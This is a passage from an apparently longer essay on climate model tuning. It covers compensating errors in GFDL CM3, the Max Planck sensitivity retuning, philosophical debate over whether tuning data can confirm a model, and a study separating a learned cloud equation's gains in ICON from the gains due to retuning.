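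All three versions simulated nearly the same climate for 1981–2000, so the usual comparison with present-day observations could hardly have told them apart. But their warming over the twentieth century differed greatly. The last column of the table comes from a later satellite test.

| Version | Threshold radius | Twentieth-century warming | Match with satellite data on rain formation |
|---|---|---|---|
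| CM3w | 6.0 µm | 0.57°C | Worst |
| CM3 (standard) | 8.2 µm | 0.22°C | Intermediate |
| CM3c | 10.6 µm | Almost none | Best |

The observed warming was 0.53 to 0.59°C, so only CM3w came close. The cooling effect of aerosols through clouds differed by up to 1.2 watts per square metre between versions. Dividing that by a typical κ − λ of 2 gives a predicted difference in warming of 0.6°C, almost exactly the difference between CM3w and CM3c.

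Someone who had only the temperature record would choose CM3w. Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens (2013), in *Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations*, checked the threshold against clouds instead. Suzuki and Jing (2017) describe the method in *Process-oriented evaluation of warm rain process in global models with satellite observations*. It combines data from instruments on two satellites. CloudSat's radar detects drizzle and rain inside clouds, and MODIS, an imager on the other satellite, measures the size of droplets near the cloud top and how opaque the cloud is. The researchers group clouds by droplet size and calculate the strength of the radar echo at each depth within the cloud. They do the same with the model's clouds and compare the patterns.

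In the satellite data, clouds with droplets smaller than 10 micrometres rarely produce rain, and drizzle appears to begin between 10 and 15. This fits a threshold of 10.6 micrometres much better than one of 6.0. Suzuki and colleagues found that the threshold with the best temperature trend reproduced the satellite statistics worst, and vice versa. They infer that CM3 contains compensating errors.

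CM3c hardly warms, so by the warming equation its total forcing must be close to zero, and no realistic sensitivity could turn that into half a degree of warming. If a threshold near 10.6 is right, some other part of the model is probably making aerosol cooling too strong, and CM3w offsets the excess cooling by starting rain too early.

Jing and Suzuki found the same conflict in MIROC5.2, a Japanese model, after replacing its standard rain formula with one that slows rain formation more sharply when droplets are numerous. They rescaled the new formula to keep the energy balance comparable. Rain formation then agreed better with satellite observations, but aerosol cooling through clouds rose from 1.06 to 3.05 watts per square metre, enough to cancel the entire greenhouse forcing of about 3.00.

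Much of that increase came from a feedback in the model. Rain washes aerosols out of the air, so when aerosols suppress rain, more of them stay aloft and suppress it further. When Jing and Suzuki switched this feedback off, the cooling fell to 1.00 watt per square metre. They suspect that the model also lacks processes through which pollution can thin clouds, such as the faster evaporation of smaller droplets. Satellite data sometimes show such thinning, but global models, including CM3 and MIROC5.2, generally simulate more cloud water when aerosols increase.

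Not every tuned model has such a wide range of possible futures. In *Does Model Calibration Reduce Uncertainty in Climate Projections?*, Tett, Gregory and colleagues (2022) tuned an older British model to 21 observations of the present-day atmosphere, starting from extreme parameter values, and obtained 15 different settings. With these settings, the model's responses to carbon dioxide varied two to six times less than those of the models in the last two rounds of CMIP. For this model at least, present-day observations constrained the response well, and Tett and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between models to differences in structure. But the future experiments changed only carbon dioxide, so they didn't measure the response to aerosols, which distinguished the versions of CM3. Tett and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which variants of the same British model matched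 observed climate change but projected widely different futures.

### The dispute over tuning to past warming

In Hourdin and colleagues' 2014 poll, 35% of modellers rated twentieth-century warming a very important or decisive target, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. Twenty-one per cent of centres used simulations of the twentieth century to adjust their parameters. Modellers who leave the record out want to keep it as an independent check, while others think it is too valuable to ignore. Even modellers who accept the target disagree about whether they may reach it by adjusting the forcing, the sensitivity or both.

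Isaac Held, a climate scientist at GFDL, argues for tuning models to the temperature record because physical reasoning and other observations still leave a wide range of possible forcings and sensitivities (Held 2016, *Tuning to the global mean temperature record*, a blog post that discusses the CM3 results). Held prefers to study models that offer a viable explanation of twentieth-century warming, even if they fit some cloud observations less well. On this view, the conflict in CM3 is an ordinary consequence of working with an imperfect model, and modellers have to decide how much weight to give each observation.

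Choosing a model this way is reasonable for studying the past century but riskier for projections. CM3w's aerosol cooling may be about right, but it depends on rain that starts too early, and nobody knows whether the errors would keep canceling as pollution falls and temperatures rise.

Held also doubts that modellers can fully prevent the temperature record from influencing their decisions. Two kinds of short atmospheric run are enough to predict roughly how much a model will warm. In one, modellers raise the sea surface temperature uniformly and see how much more energy escapes, which gives an estimate of λ. In the other, they hold the sea surface temperature fixed and switch from pre-industrial to present-day greenhouse gases and aerosols, which gives an estimate of F. A group that rejects a new cloud scheme because these numbers look wrong has let the temperature record influence its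 model without simulating the twentieth century. A group that stops adjusting its model at the first good match may also have let the record influence it. Held thinks it reasonable to assume some tuning, deliberate or not, in any model that fits the record well.

The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg chose to tune its model openly. In 2013 its modellers corrected programming errors in their atmospheric model and found that its equilibrium sensitivity had doubled to about 7°C, because low tropical clouds now disappeared quickly as the climate warmed. The previous version, at 3.5°C, had already warmed more than observed over the twentieth century. The modellers didn't want to restore the errors and had no plans at the time to add aerosol effects that could offset the warming, so they decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3°C, as Mauritsen and Roeckner describe.

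Measuring sensitivity in the full coupled model takes weeks to months, so the team used a shortcut much like the first of Held's short runs. They ran the atmosphere model for ten simulated years with observed sea surface temperatures and for another ten with the sea surface 4°C warmer. The change in the energy balance per degree gave λ, which they compared with λ in the previous version to estimate the new sensitivity. Both runs finished overnight, so the team could check each change the next day.

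The most effective parameter for lowering the sensitivity was how fast small convective clouds mix with the surrounding air. In the corrected model, nearly all low cloud lay in the lowest kilometre, which convection dried out as the climate warmed. Stronger mixing left more moisture between about one and three kilometres up, where new cloud layers could form and offset some of the cloud loss below. Later changes raised the sensitivity back to 4.8°C. Some adjustments that lowered the sensitivity conflicted with other goals, such as realistic Arctic sea ice and enough rain over tropical land. The final model has a sensitivity of about 2.8°C.

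The average of 100 historical simulations with the tuned model follows the observed warming closely, and the observations only occasionally fall outside the range of the individual runs. But the model's sensitivity of 2.8°C is not independent evidence that the Earth's sensitivity is near 3°C, because the team aimed for about 3°C. Mauritsen and Roeckner say that their actual target was the temperature record and that adjusting sensitivity was only a way to match it. They also acknowledge that they chose 3°C based on collective experience in 2014, without working out in detail what past warming implied.

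They then asked what would have happened if they had kept the 7°C sensitivity and strengthened the aerosol cooling instead. They used a simple model with an upper layer and a deep ocean layer, which reproduced the full model's warming well. With a sensitivity of 7°C and no other change, the simple model warmed about 0.5°C too much. Increasing the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total warming but made the simulated climate too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, whereas greenhouse forcing rose more steadily, so the two could not cancel in every decade.

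The timing of past warming is therefore a stricter test than the total. It also distinguishes the two runs better than the planet's energy imbalance in 2011, which was 0.76 watts per square metre in the standard run and 0.80 in the run with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling. Both values fall within the observed range of 0.71 ± 0.10. Several high-sensitivity models from the sixth round of CMIP have the same cold period. Winton (2020) reports something similar for CM4.0, a later GFDL model. A simple estimate from its simulated historical warming is well below its true sensitivity, but methods that use the detailed course of warming indicate that it is probably too sensitive.

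Some cancelling errors don't show up in the timing of warming. The geographical pattern of ocean warming can temporarily increase the loss of heat to space, and Mauritsen and Roeckner think a stronger version of this effect could hide a model's high sensitivity without distorting its temperature curve. Hourdin and colleagues suggest building models with extreme sensitivities that still match the observed warming, then testing them against other evidence, such as mid-century temperatures or the climate of the last ice age.

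## Whether data used for tuning can also confirm a model

The Hamburg model follows past warming closely because its developers tuned it to do so. Many climate scientists hold that a match produced by tuning gives no reason to trust a model. In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, Randall and Wood wrote that agreement with a tuned quantity "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". The 2013 assessment warned that even quantities closely related to the tuned ones provide only weak tests. On this view, scientists should tune a model with some data and test it with different data, and using the same data for both is double counting.

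The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that scientists can properly use the same data both to tune a model and to confirm it. In their technical sense of "confirm", evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim even slightly more probable, so a confirmed claim can still be improbable.

### Worrall's rule

The philosopher John Worrall made the common view more precise in *Error, tests and theory confirmation* (2010). He argued that data used to choose one version of a theory support that version over the others but don't support the general theory. For a climate model, this means that tuning data support the chosen parameter values over other values but don't support the model's structure.

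*Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl 2016) illustrates the rule with a case from astronomy. Seen from Earth, the planets sometimes reverse their motion across the sky. Ptolemy's theory, which puts the Earth at the centre, could reproduce these reversals once astronomers adjusted it to fit them. In Copernicus's theory the reversals follow from the basic geometry, because the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun and overtake one another. The reversals therefore seem to support Copernicus's general theory, but only the adjusted version of Ptolemy's.

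In some cases, data used for tuning cannot also confirm a model. Steele and Werndl compare two formulas, z = ax + by + c and z = dx + ey² + f, and assume that the observations contain no error. Three observations fix the three unknown numbers in each formula. Both formulas then fit perfectly, so these observations give no reason to prefer either. For a fourth observation, not used in tuning, at x = 3 and y = 4, the first formula predicts 10 and the second 11.1. The observed value is 10, which refutes the second formula.

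This division holds only if every version of both formulas is equally probable at the start and the observations are exact. When observations contain errors, no setting is completely ruled out, and each new observation changes the best estimate a little. Worrall suggests that even then only some of the data are needed to fix the parameters, so the rest can be used to test the theory. Steele and Werndl object that splitting the data this way throws away information about the parameters.

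### The likelihood of a structure

Steele and Werndl's own argument is Bayesian. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence E changes the odds between two rival hypotheses according to how probable E is under each, which is called the hypothesis's likelihood. If E is five times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, the odds shift by a factor of five in favor of the first.

Each setting of a model has a likelihood, because it makes definite predictions. Tuning compares settings by how well they predict the data, so tuning data always support some settings over others. Steele and Werndl call this double counting I and expect nobody to object to it. In double counting II, which Worrall's rule forbids, the data that select a setting also support the structure. A structure makes no definite prediction until someone chooses a setting. Its likelihood is therefore an average over all its settings,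 weighted by how plausible each one was before the evidence came in:

P(E | S) = Σᵢ P(E | S, θᵢ) × P(θᵢ | S)

Here S is the structure and θᵢ is one of its settings.

In an invented example, a measurement has ten possible outcomes, and each has a probability of 0.1 if structure S is irrelevant to the process. S has ten equally plausible settings, and each produces a different outcome. Exactly one setting matches whichever outcome occurs, so the likelihood of S is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as the probability of the outcome without S. Tuning therefore identifies a setting without changing the credibility of S, which is consistent with Worrall's rule. The thermometer in melting ice is a case of this kind.

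Now suppose that the ten settings can produce only two of the ten outcomes, five settings for each, and that one of those two outcomes occurs. Five settings match, so the likelihood of S is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0.1 if S is irrelevant. The odds on S rise by a factor of five, so if its probability was 50% beforehand, it is now 83%. The same measurement tuned S, because it eliminated half the settings, and supported S, because eight of the ten outcomes would have refuted it.

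Agreement with the data used for tuning therefore supports a model's structure to the degree that tuning could have failed. Steele and Werndl report that Schurz reached a similar view in 2014. He argued that Worrall's examples all involve theories that scientists could have fitted to any possible data, and that a good fit can support a theory without this flexibility.

The criterion needs care because the gain also depends on the rival theories. If a rival predicted the observed outcome with certainty, its likelihood would be 1, and the measurement would favour it over S by two to one.

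A perfect fit can count against a structure. Suppose S can produce all ten outcomes, but physical evidence gives one setting a probability of 0.82 and each of the other nine 0.02. If the observed outcome requires one of those nine, tuning still finds a perfect fit, but the outcome's probability under S is only 0.02, compared with 0.1 if S were irrelevant. Similarly, CM3 matched past warming only with a rain threshold that satellite data contradict.

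The answer also depends on which settings the modeller allows. If the two-outcome example had twice as many settings, and none of the new ones could produce the observed outcome, the likelihood of S would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. For climate models this is a serious weakness, because the allowed range of a cloud parameter is often a matter of judgement. Modellers have to make such judgements themselves before they can use Steele and Werndl's formula to combine them.

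### Tuned matches that could have failed

By this criterion, a match with the global energy balance is very weak evidence for a cloud scheme, because modellers can usually reach the balance whether or not the scheme is sound. A match with total warming since 1850 is only slightly stronger evidence. The timing of the warming is a better test, since Mauritsen and Roeckner could not match it by combining high climate sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling.

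History matching gives a rough way to compare schemes. If 30% of one scheme's settings pass and 3% of another's, and all settings were equally plausible to begin with, the data favour the first scheme by about ten to one. But that ratio depends on the ranges allowed for the settings and on the tolerance for structural error.

Models often fail to match past warming. RealClimate (2016), a blog on climate science, reports that models from the fifth round of CMIP warmed by 0.25 to 1.17°C between 1900 and 1999, a spread too wide for the models to have been precisely tuned to past warming. A good match was therefore not automatic. But the spread doesn't show that any particular model structure was unable to match the warming. Some groups never tried to match it, and a model that fails at one setting may succeed at another, as CM3 did.

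Steele and Werndl find double counting in published climate studies that nobody considers suspect. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared the temperature record with simple climate models, some of which included both natural and human influences on the climate and others only human ones. They varied climate sensitivity between 1 and 5°C and aerosol forcing between 0 and −3 watts per square metre. All the versions that fitted best included natural influences and had aerosol forcing weaker than −1.5. The same record thus narrowed the range for aerosol forcing and favoured models that included natural influences. Harvey and Kaufmann used an ordinary statistical test, so the Bayesian reading is Steele and Werndl's reconstruction.

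*The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) describes a second case. In 2007 Stone and colleagues took the patterns of temperature change that greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution, volcanic eruptions and the Sun should each produce. They calculated how much to scale each pattern so that the sum best reproduced the global temperature record from 1940 to 2005. The scale factors for greenhouse gases, sulphates and eruptions were all clearly different from zero, and Stone and colleagues took this as evidence for a model that includes all three. The same fit estimated the factors and provided the evidence for including those influences. It was a fair test because any of the factors could have come out close to zero.

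### Evidence that modellers have already counted

Bayesian reasoning goes wrong if it updates on evidence that the starting probabilities already reflect. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who finds an earring and some strands of hair at a crime scene, concludes that a rich lady visiting the manor is the most likely killer, and then cites the earring and the hair as further evidence against her. Philosophers discuss such cases as the problem of old evidence.

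Climate modellers can easily make this mistake, because they have usually discarded the structures that could not fit the record. Suppose a group in the ten-outcome example begins with five structures, each able to produce a different pair of outcomes. The group gives each structure a probability of 10% and leaves 50% for the possibility that none is relevant. Whatever the outcome, one structure fits. Its probability rises from 10% to 50%, and the other four drop to zero.

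A colleague who sees only the surviving structure might give it a 50% chance of being right, apply the factor of five and arrive at 83%. That would count the measurement twice, because the group had already applied the factor to reach 50%. The measurement helped the group choose among its five structures, but it was not evidence that any of the five was right, because that probability stayed at 50%.

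Steele and Werndl's remedy is to count the evidence once. To do this, modellers would have to estimate how plausible a model structure would have seemed if they had never seen the data, and Steele and Werndl admit that philosophers disagree about how to construct such probabilities. This is especially hard for the warming record, because every climate modeller knows it and, as Held pointed out, it can influence decisions long before anyone simulates the twentieth century. Steele and Werndl insist that separate data are not the remedy, but new data have a practical advantage because nobody has to guess what modellers would have believed without them.

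### A future unlike the past

Policymakers mostly want to know whether a model's predictions will be accurate in a warmer climate, and past data may not help answer that. Steele and Werndl consider a formula that only has to predict future values. If the formula's past behaviour is linked to its future behaviour, old observations can help to choose its parameters. But if every possible future is compatible with the same range of pasts, all the likelihoods are equal, and the old observations give no reason to prefer one parameter setting or model structure over another.

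Stainforth and colleagues took a similar position in 2007. They wrote that climate forecasts concern a state of the system that nobody has experienced, so scientists can neither calibrate a model for that state nor confirm its usefulness there. Others, including Randall and Wood, think past values of at least some important quantities constrain future ones.

Whether tuning data can also confirm a model probably depends on the quantity being predicted. The greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide rests on well-understood physics that will still apply in 2100. The response of low clouds to warming is far less certain, and a parameter that suits today's clouds may not suit future ones. Holding back some of the past data for testing would not solve this problem. With O'Hagan's machine, the held-out observations would also have come from low effort, so they would not have tested the model at high effort.

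### Alternatives nobody has specified

So far the evidence has favoured one specified hypothesis over another. To say that it supports a model overall, scientists have to compare the model with every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this unspecified remainder the catch-all. For a model M with one known rival N and a catch-all C, the likelihood ratio is

P(E | M) / [P(E | N) × P(N | not M) + P(E | C) × P(C | not M)]

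Suppose model M gives the evidence a probability of 0.5 and model N gives it 0.1. If M is false, there is a 60% chance that N is right and a 40% chance that the truth is some unknown alternative. If the unknown alternatives also give the evidence a probability of 0.1, the evidence multiplies the odds on M by five. If they give it 0.9, the probability of the evidence if M is false rises to 0.42, and the odds on M are multiplied by only 1.2. We can't tell which figure is right, because nobody can calculate what an unspecified model predicts.

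Knutti and colleagues faced this problem in a 2003 study that used past surface and ocean warming to constrain projections up to 2100. Steele and Werndl interpret them as treating the good fit as support for their model because the model could easily have failed to reproduce the data. That argument is sensible by the criterion above, but it also requires an estimate of how often a seriously incomplete model would have fitted equally well. Steele and Werndl point out that climate models have temperature errors of several degrees in many regions, and that many scientists attribute these to missing processes that could matter more in future. If so, the catch-all can't be neglected. Modellers can still say that the data favour one model over another, but not how much confidence either deserves.

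### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks how severely a hypothesis has been tested and doesn't assign it a probability. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) says that a hypothesis has passed a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. Severity depends on the whole procedure that led to the hypothesis, including any search through the data. Mayo (2014) treats double counting as one such procedure, in which a rule uses data to construct a hypothesis that fits them and then uses the same data as evidence for it.

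In the ten-outcome example, the structure that can match every outcome has passed no test, because tuning would have succeeded even if the structure were irrelevant. The structure that can match only two outcomes would have fitted by chance 20% of the time, so its severity is 0.8, which is respectable but below the 0.95 that scientists often require. The search through five structures was certain to find a match, so its success is no evidence that any of them is relevant. Mayo's approach agrees with the Bayesian one on all three points.

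Hitchcock and Sober are Mayo's best-known opponents on this question. Their *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) describes Marsha, who measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 cm long, give or take 1 cm. She based this hypothesis on her data, and would have reported a length that fitted the reading whatever the desk's true length. Hitchcock and Sober argue that Mayo's criterion therefore rules out a perfectly good measurement. If Mayo avoids this by ignoring how Marsha arrived at the hypothesis, they say, the criterion also allows dishonest searches through data.

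Mayo replies that they have confused two probabilities. Marsha's procedure is certain to produce some answer, but it rarely produces a false one, and only false answers reduce severity. Hunting for correlations can easily produce a false answer. Suppose a researcher compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on twenty health outcomes and reports only the most striking difference, which would arise by chance 5% of the time on a single outcome. If none of the differences is real, the probability of finding at least one that striking is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the severity is 0.36 rather than 0.95. Choosing the best of many AI models on a single benchmark carries a similar risk.

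Tuning resembles Marsha's measurement when modellers already trust the structure and only want a parameter value, but it resembles the hunt for correlations when they try many schemes and present the one that fits. Mayo also describes a procedure that rescues a theory from every failure by adding another assumption. A modelling group would be following this procedure if it always kept its cloud scheme and attributed each mismatch to an error elsewhere, such as in the aerosols. The fact that the group kept the scheme would then be no evidence for it, because the group would have kept a bad scheme too.

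Mayo concludes on the blog Error Statistics that new data are neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe test. A model can easily pass a test on new data that closely resemble the old. The main difficulty in climate science is working out how often a wrong model would have passed. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) recommends that scientists state clearly which errors they expect and build up what Mayo calls an error repertoire, a stock of known mistakes to guide later analysis. This would make tests more thorough, but it can't provide error rates for undiscovered mistakes.

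### Overfitting and hidden faults

For Hitchcock and Sober, the risk in tuning is overfitting. Observations contain random noise as well as regular patterns, and a flexible formula can fit both. It then matches the existing data very well but predicts new data badly, because the noise will be different. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a fault only when the method does nothing to prevent overfitting.

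Cross-validation is one method that uses the same data to tune and confirm a model. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits the model to the others, predicts the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. Suppose three successive measurements are 10, 13 and 11. A sloping line fits all three slightly better than a flat one. But when the analyst leaves out each measurement in turn, the flat line misses it by 1.7 on average and the sloping line by 4.2, because the slope was mostly fitting noise.

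After choosing the better formula, the analyst fits it again to all the data. Cross-validation therefore breaks Worrall's rule, because the analyst uses every observation both to choose the formula and to set its parameters. But it is consistent with the idea behind the rule, because each prediction is of an observation left out of the fit that produced it. Steele and Werndl conclude that new data can have a special role even if double counting is allowed.

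The Akaike information criterion reaches a similar result without leaving anything out. In the version for small samples, the score is

−ln(L)/n + p/n + p(p + 1) / [n(n − p − 1)]

where L is the likelihood of the best-fitting setting, n the number of observations and p the number of adjustable parameters. A lower score is better. The first term measures the fit, and it is too optimistic because the same data chose the setting. The other two terms correct for this. With 20 observations the correction is about 0.12 for two parameters and 0.46 for six, so four extra parameters have to improve the fit considerably to be worth including. As the number of observations grows, this criterion and leave-one-out cross-validation give nearly the same answer.

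Both methods assume that the observations are independent and that future ones will come from the same source. Climate data meet neither condition well, since one warm year tends to follow another and the climate is changing. The methods also fail to detect compensating errors, which are systematic, not random. If a model's excessive aerosol cooling offsets its excessive sensitivity in every decade, the two errors will also cancel in whichever year the analyst leaves out.

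The philosopher Mathias Frisch gives a different reason for valuing predictions. In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014), he explains that a successful prediction can be evidence that a model has good features that are hard to detect in any other way. In *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (2014), he defends weak predictivism, the view that in some cases, including climate tuning, a successful prediction supports a model more than a fit to known data does. He rejects both the ban on using tuning data for confirmation and Steele and Werndl's claim that tuning is simply hypothesis testing.

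Suppose that half of all tuned models represent clouds well and half rely on errors that cancel, and that nobody can tell which is which by inspecting the code. Both kinds match the tuning target, so matching it doesn't show which kind a model is. Models that represent clouds well match an observation nobody tuned to 80% of the time, and the others match it 20% of the time. A match with that observation therefore raises the probability that a model represents clouds well from 50% to 80%.

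A Bayesian can accept this calculation, because it uses the same likelihoods that Steele and Werndl use. Frisch and they disagree mainly about how often a tuned match is uninformative. Steele and Werndl emphasise cases where tuning could have failed, while Frisch is concerned with models so complicated that modellers can't easily tell why tuning succeeded. For full climate models, Frisch's concern seems more pressing. The examples of double counting that Steele and Werndl find in practice involve simple models or a few scale factors, whose possible outcomes are much easier to survey.

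The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that data only appear to support a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and these grounds make it more credible than one built merely to fit. If Keynes is right, a cloud scheme derived from physical reasoning deserves some credit even after tuning, and modellers should state that reasoning instead of relying on whether the scheme came before the data.

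### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that scientists should test whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose. Its developers already know that it isn't true in every respect, because it simplifies clouds and omits some processes. Steele and Werndl adopt Parker's view, so a successful test should confirm that a model is adequate for a purpose such as predicting changes in global surface temperature over the next fifty years, to within 0.5°C, under one emissions scenario.

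A model's purpose determines which data are relevant. Past temperature changes seem relevant to predicting temperature, but past rainfall is relevant only if scientists understand how rainfall and temperature are connected. If they don't, a good match with rainfall data shouldn't raise their confidence in the temperature forecast, whether or not they tuned the model to those data.

In *Climate Science*, Parker (2024) applies the same standard to datasets. NASA's record of global temperature gives an estimate and a margin of error for each year since 1880. The margins for many years overlap, so the record can't reliably rank every year by temperature, but it may still be good enough to show that 2015 was hotter than 2000. Parker contrasts this approach with the idea that a dataset is better the more closely it matches the world. A closer match is usually welcome, but the task may not require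 it, and other features, such as a convenient format, can also matter.

The same distinction explains how tuning can improve a model without supporting its physics. O'Hagan's fitted efficiency was better for predicting the machine's output, even though it was a worse estimate of the machine's actual efficiency. Likewise, tuning the energy balance makes a climate model more suitable for long simulations but does not show that the cloud scheme is right.

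Adequacy complicates the Bayesian calculation, which assumes that only one of the competing hypotheses can be true. Suppose one formula predicts 11 and another predicts 12, and a formula is adequate if its prediction is within 2 of the true value. If the true value is 11.5, both are adequate. Steele and Werndl mention this difficulty but don't resolve it. Modellers can avoid it by asking separately whether each model is adequate, but they then have to compare each model with the catch-all.

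In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) extend Parker's standard to machine learning. They argue that a high rank on a benchmark does not show that a learned climate model is useful for a particular study. Of the 60 papers they examined that cite ACE2, one such model, only two had used it in a concrete application. Few users, then, have tested ACE2 on their own problems. This doesn't prove that the model is inadequate, since researchers may prefer familiar tools.

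In *The Epistemic Implications of Machine Learning Methods in Climate Science*, Kawamleh makes a stronger objection to replacing parameterisations with neural networks. She argues that the networks make predictions less reliable because they don't represent physical processes, and that this explains why they so often fail in conditions unlike their training data. The likelihood criterion also gives reason for caution, because a large network can fit almost any training data, so a good fit is little evidence about its structure. But hand-written schemes also contain tuned numbers with no exact counterpart in nature, so the two kinds of scheme differ partly in degree.

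## Separating the credit due to a learned cloud scheme from the credit due to retuning

Modellers who put a learned scheme into a climate model usually have to retune the model, because they had adjusted its other parameters to suit the old scheme. If the simulated climate then improves, part of the improvement may come from the retuning, because retuning can improve a model even when its schemes stay the same.

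In *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery*, Arthur Grundner and co-workers replaced the Sundqvist cloud scheme in ICON with a learned equation and retuned the model. They then retuned the model with the old scheme in the same way, so the credit due to the learned equation can be separated from the credit due to retuning.

### A cloud equation learned from simulations

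Grundner and colleagues had already published the equation in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*. They found it by symbolic regression, a kind of machine learning that tries many combinations of mathematical operations and looks for short formulas that fit the data well. The data came from global simulations that resolve storms, averaged over larger boxes. The equation gives the cloud fraction C as a sum of three terms:

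C = I₁(H, T) + I₂(dH/dz) + I₃(q_c, q_i)

- I₁ depends on relative humidity H and temperature T. It generally gives more cloud to moister and colder boxes.
- I₂ depends on how quickly humidity changes with height z. It helps the equation represent marine stratocumulus, the thin sheets of low cloud that cover large areas of cool ocean.
- I₃ depends on the amounts of cloud water q_c and cloud ice q_i, and equals −1 / (q_c/a₈ + q_i/a₉ + ε), where a₈, a₉ and ε are adjustable numbers. With the learned values, it subtracts 0.94 from the cloud fraction of a box without any water or ice, but only 0.05 if each kilogram of air holds 20 milligrams of cloud water.

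The equation has ten adjustable numbers, is short enough for a physicist to inspect, and takes no more computing time than the old scheme. It was also more accurate in offline tests.

When the learned cloud scheme first ran online in ICON, without retuning, the model produced far too much cloud and its radiation clearly disagreed with observations. The offline tests could hardly have revealed this, because in those tests the reference simulation supplied the humidity and cloud water. In ICON, these quantities come from other schemes, which have errors.

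### Tuning in four stages

Grundner's team tuned 24 parameters with the Nelder-Mead algorithm. Ten were in the learned cloud equation, and the other 14 were in ICON's schemes for convection, cloud microphysics, turbulence and cloud optical properties. The team tuned them to match 11 targets. Ten were global averages: reflected sunlight, outgoing infrared, the net energy balance, the effects of clouds on sunlight and on infrared, cloud cover, precipitation, cloud ice, cloud water and water vapour. The eleventh was cloud cover over the Southeast Pacific.

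Each target has an observed range. A result inside the range adds nothing to the score, while a result outside adds its distance from the nearest end of the range, divided by the range's width. For example, the range for outgoing infrared is 231 to 242 watts per square metre, so a run that emits 253 adds 1.

The search went through four stages, with simulations of 2, 7, 30 and 365 days. Each stage started from the best setting found in the previous one. Clouds respond to a changed parameter within hours or days, so even a two-day run can expose a bad setting. Short runs vary more by chance, so the team set wider target ranges for them. The range for global precipitation was 2.34 to 3.42 mm a day in the shortest runs and 2.67 to 3.03 mm a day in the longest.

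This arrangement saved a lot of computing. The 741 two-day runs together covered only about four simulated years, while the last stage needed just 28 year-long runs. In that stage the team prioritized the energy balance and would accept a total score up to 25% worse to get it right. The score had reached zero in all the shorter stages, but in the year-long runs it fell only from 2.42 to 1.77, because the model could not fully achieve both enough cloud over the Southeast Pacific and the right global radiation.

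### The equally tuned baseline

The team then ran three AMIP simulations of 1979–1999. One used the new equation, and the other two used the old scheme, one tuned by the same automatic procedure and the other by hand. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the map of long-term averages for each variable.

| Variable | New equation, automatic tuning | Old scheme, automatic tuning | Old scheme, hand tuning |
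|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover (%) | 9.87 | 11.66 | 12.64 |
| Cloud liquid water (g/m²) | 27.3 | 29.6 | 33.8 |
| Cloud ice (g/m²) | 20.0 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Water vapour (kg/m²) | 2.19 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Precipitation (mm/day) | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Temperature (°C) | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.20 |

Compared with the hand-tuned model, the new equation lowers the cloud-cover error by 2.77 percentage points. With the same automatic tuning, the old scheme lowered it by 0.98 points, which leaves 1.79 points, or about two thirds of the improvement, to credit to the equation. For reflected sunlight, most of the improvement came from tuning. Automatic tuning of the old scheme reduced the error by 0.55 watts per square metre, and the new equation reduced it by only another 0.11. A comparison with the hand-tuned model alone would have credited the equation with the full 0.66.

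Most of the other variables did not improve. Cloud ice and water vapour became slightly less accurate, and precipitation and temperature hardly changed. Temperature could not change much because an AMIP run prescribes sea surface temperatures.

The old scheme also ended with a worse tuning score, 3.52 against 1.77. Both versions had the same targets and algorithm, and the old scheme used more computing, about 600 node-hours against about 400, so extra tuning effort can't explain the difference. By the likelihood criterion, this counts in favour of the new equation, since the new scheme could have failed to improve on the old one even after tuning.

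The two schemes were not treated perfectly equally, though. The old scheme has five tuned parameters and the equation has ten, so with the 14 parameters they shared, the two versions had 19 and 24. Some of the equation's advantage may come from this extra freedom. The algorithm also did not find the old scheme's best setting, since the score improved from 3.78 to 3.52 when the team adjusted the scheme's critical humidities by hand before the final search. A better search might narrow the gap further. However, the starting point probably favoured the old scheme, because the shared parameters started at values the team had tuned by hand with that scheme.

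### Regions with and without a target

The largest improvements were in low clouds over the oceans. Compared with the equally tuned old scheme, the learned scheme reduced the cloud-cover error by 76% over the Southern Ocean, 50% off Chile and Peru, 53% off Australia, 42% off Morocco, 24% off California and 20% off Namibia and Angola.

These figures are not equally strong evidence. The waters off Chile lie largely inside the Southeast Pacific region that the tuning targeted, so the good match there was not a prediction. It still counts in the equation's favor, because the old scheme had the same target and matched it less well. The other four coasts had no target of their own, but they have the same type of cloud as the Southeast Pacific, so a setting that corrects one is likely to help the rest.

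The Southern Ocean is the best evidence, because no tuning target referred to its clouds separately. They count towards global cloud cover, but a model can match a global average with almost any geographical pattern. Still, too little cloud over the Southern Ocean is a long-known fault of climate models, and a map with many regions will always contain some that improved a lot. Results got worse over Canada and Greenland, where the old scheme already produced too much cloud and the new equation produced even more. The global error, which includes both gains and losses, fell by 15%.

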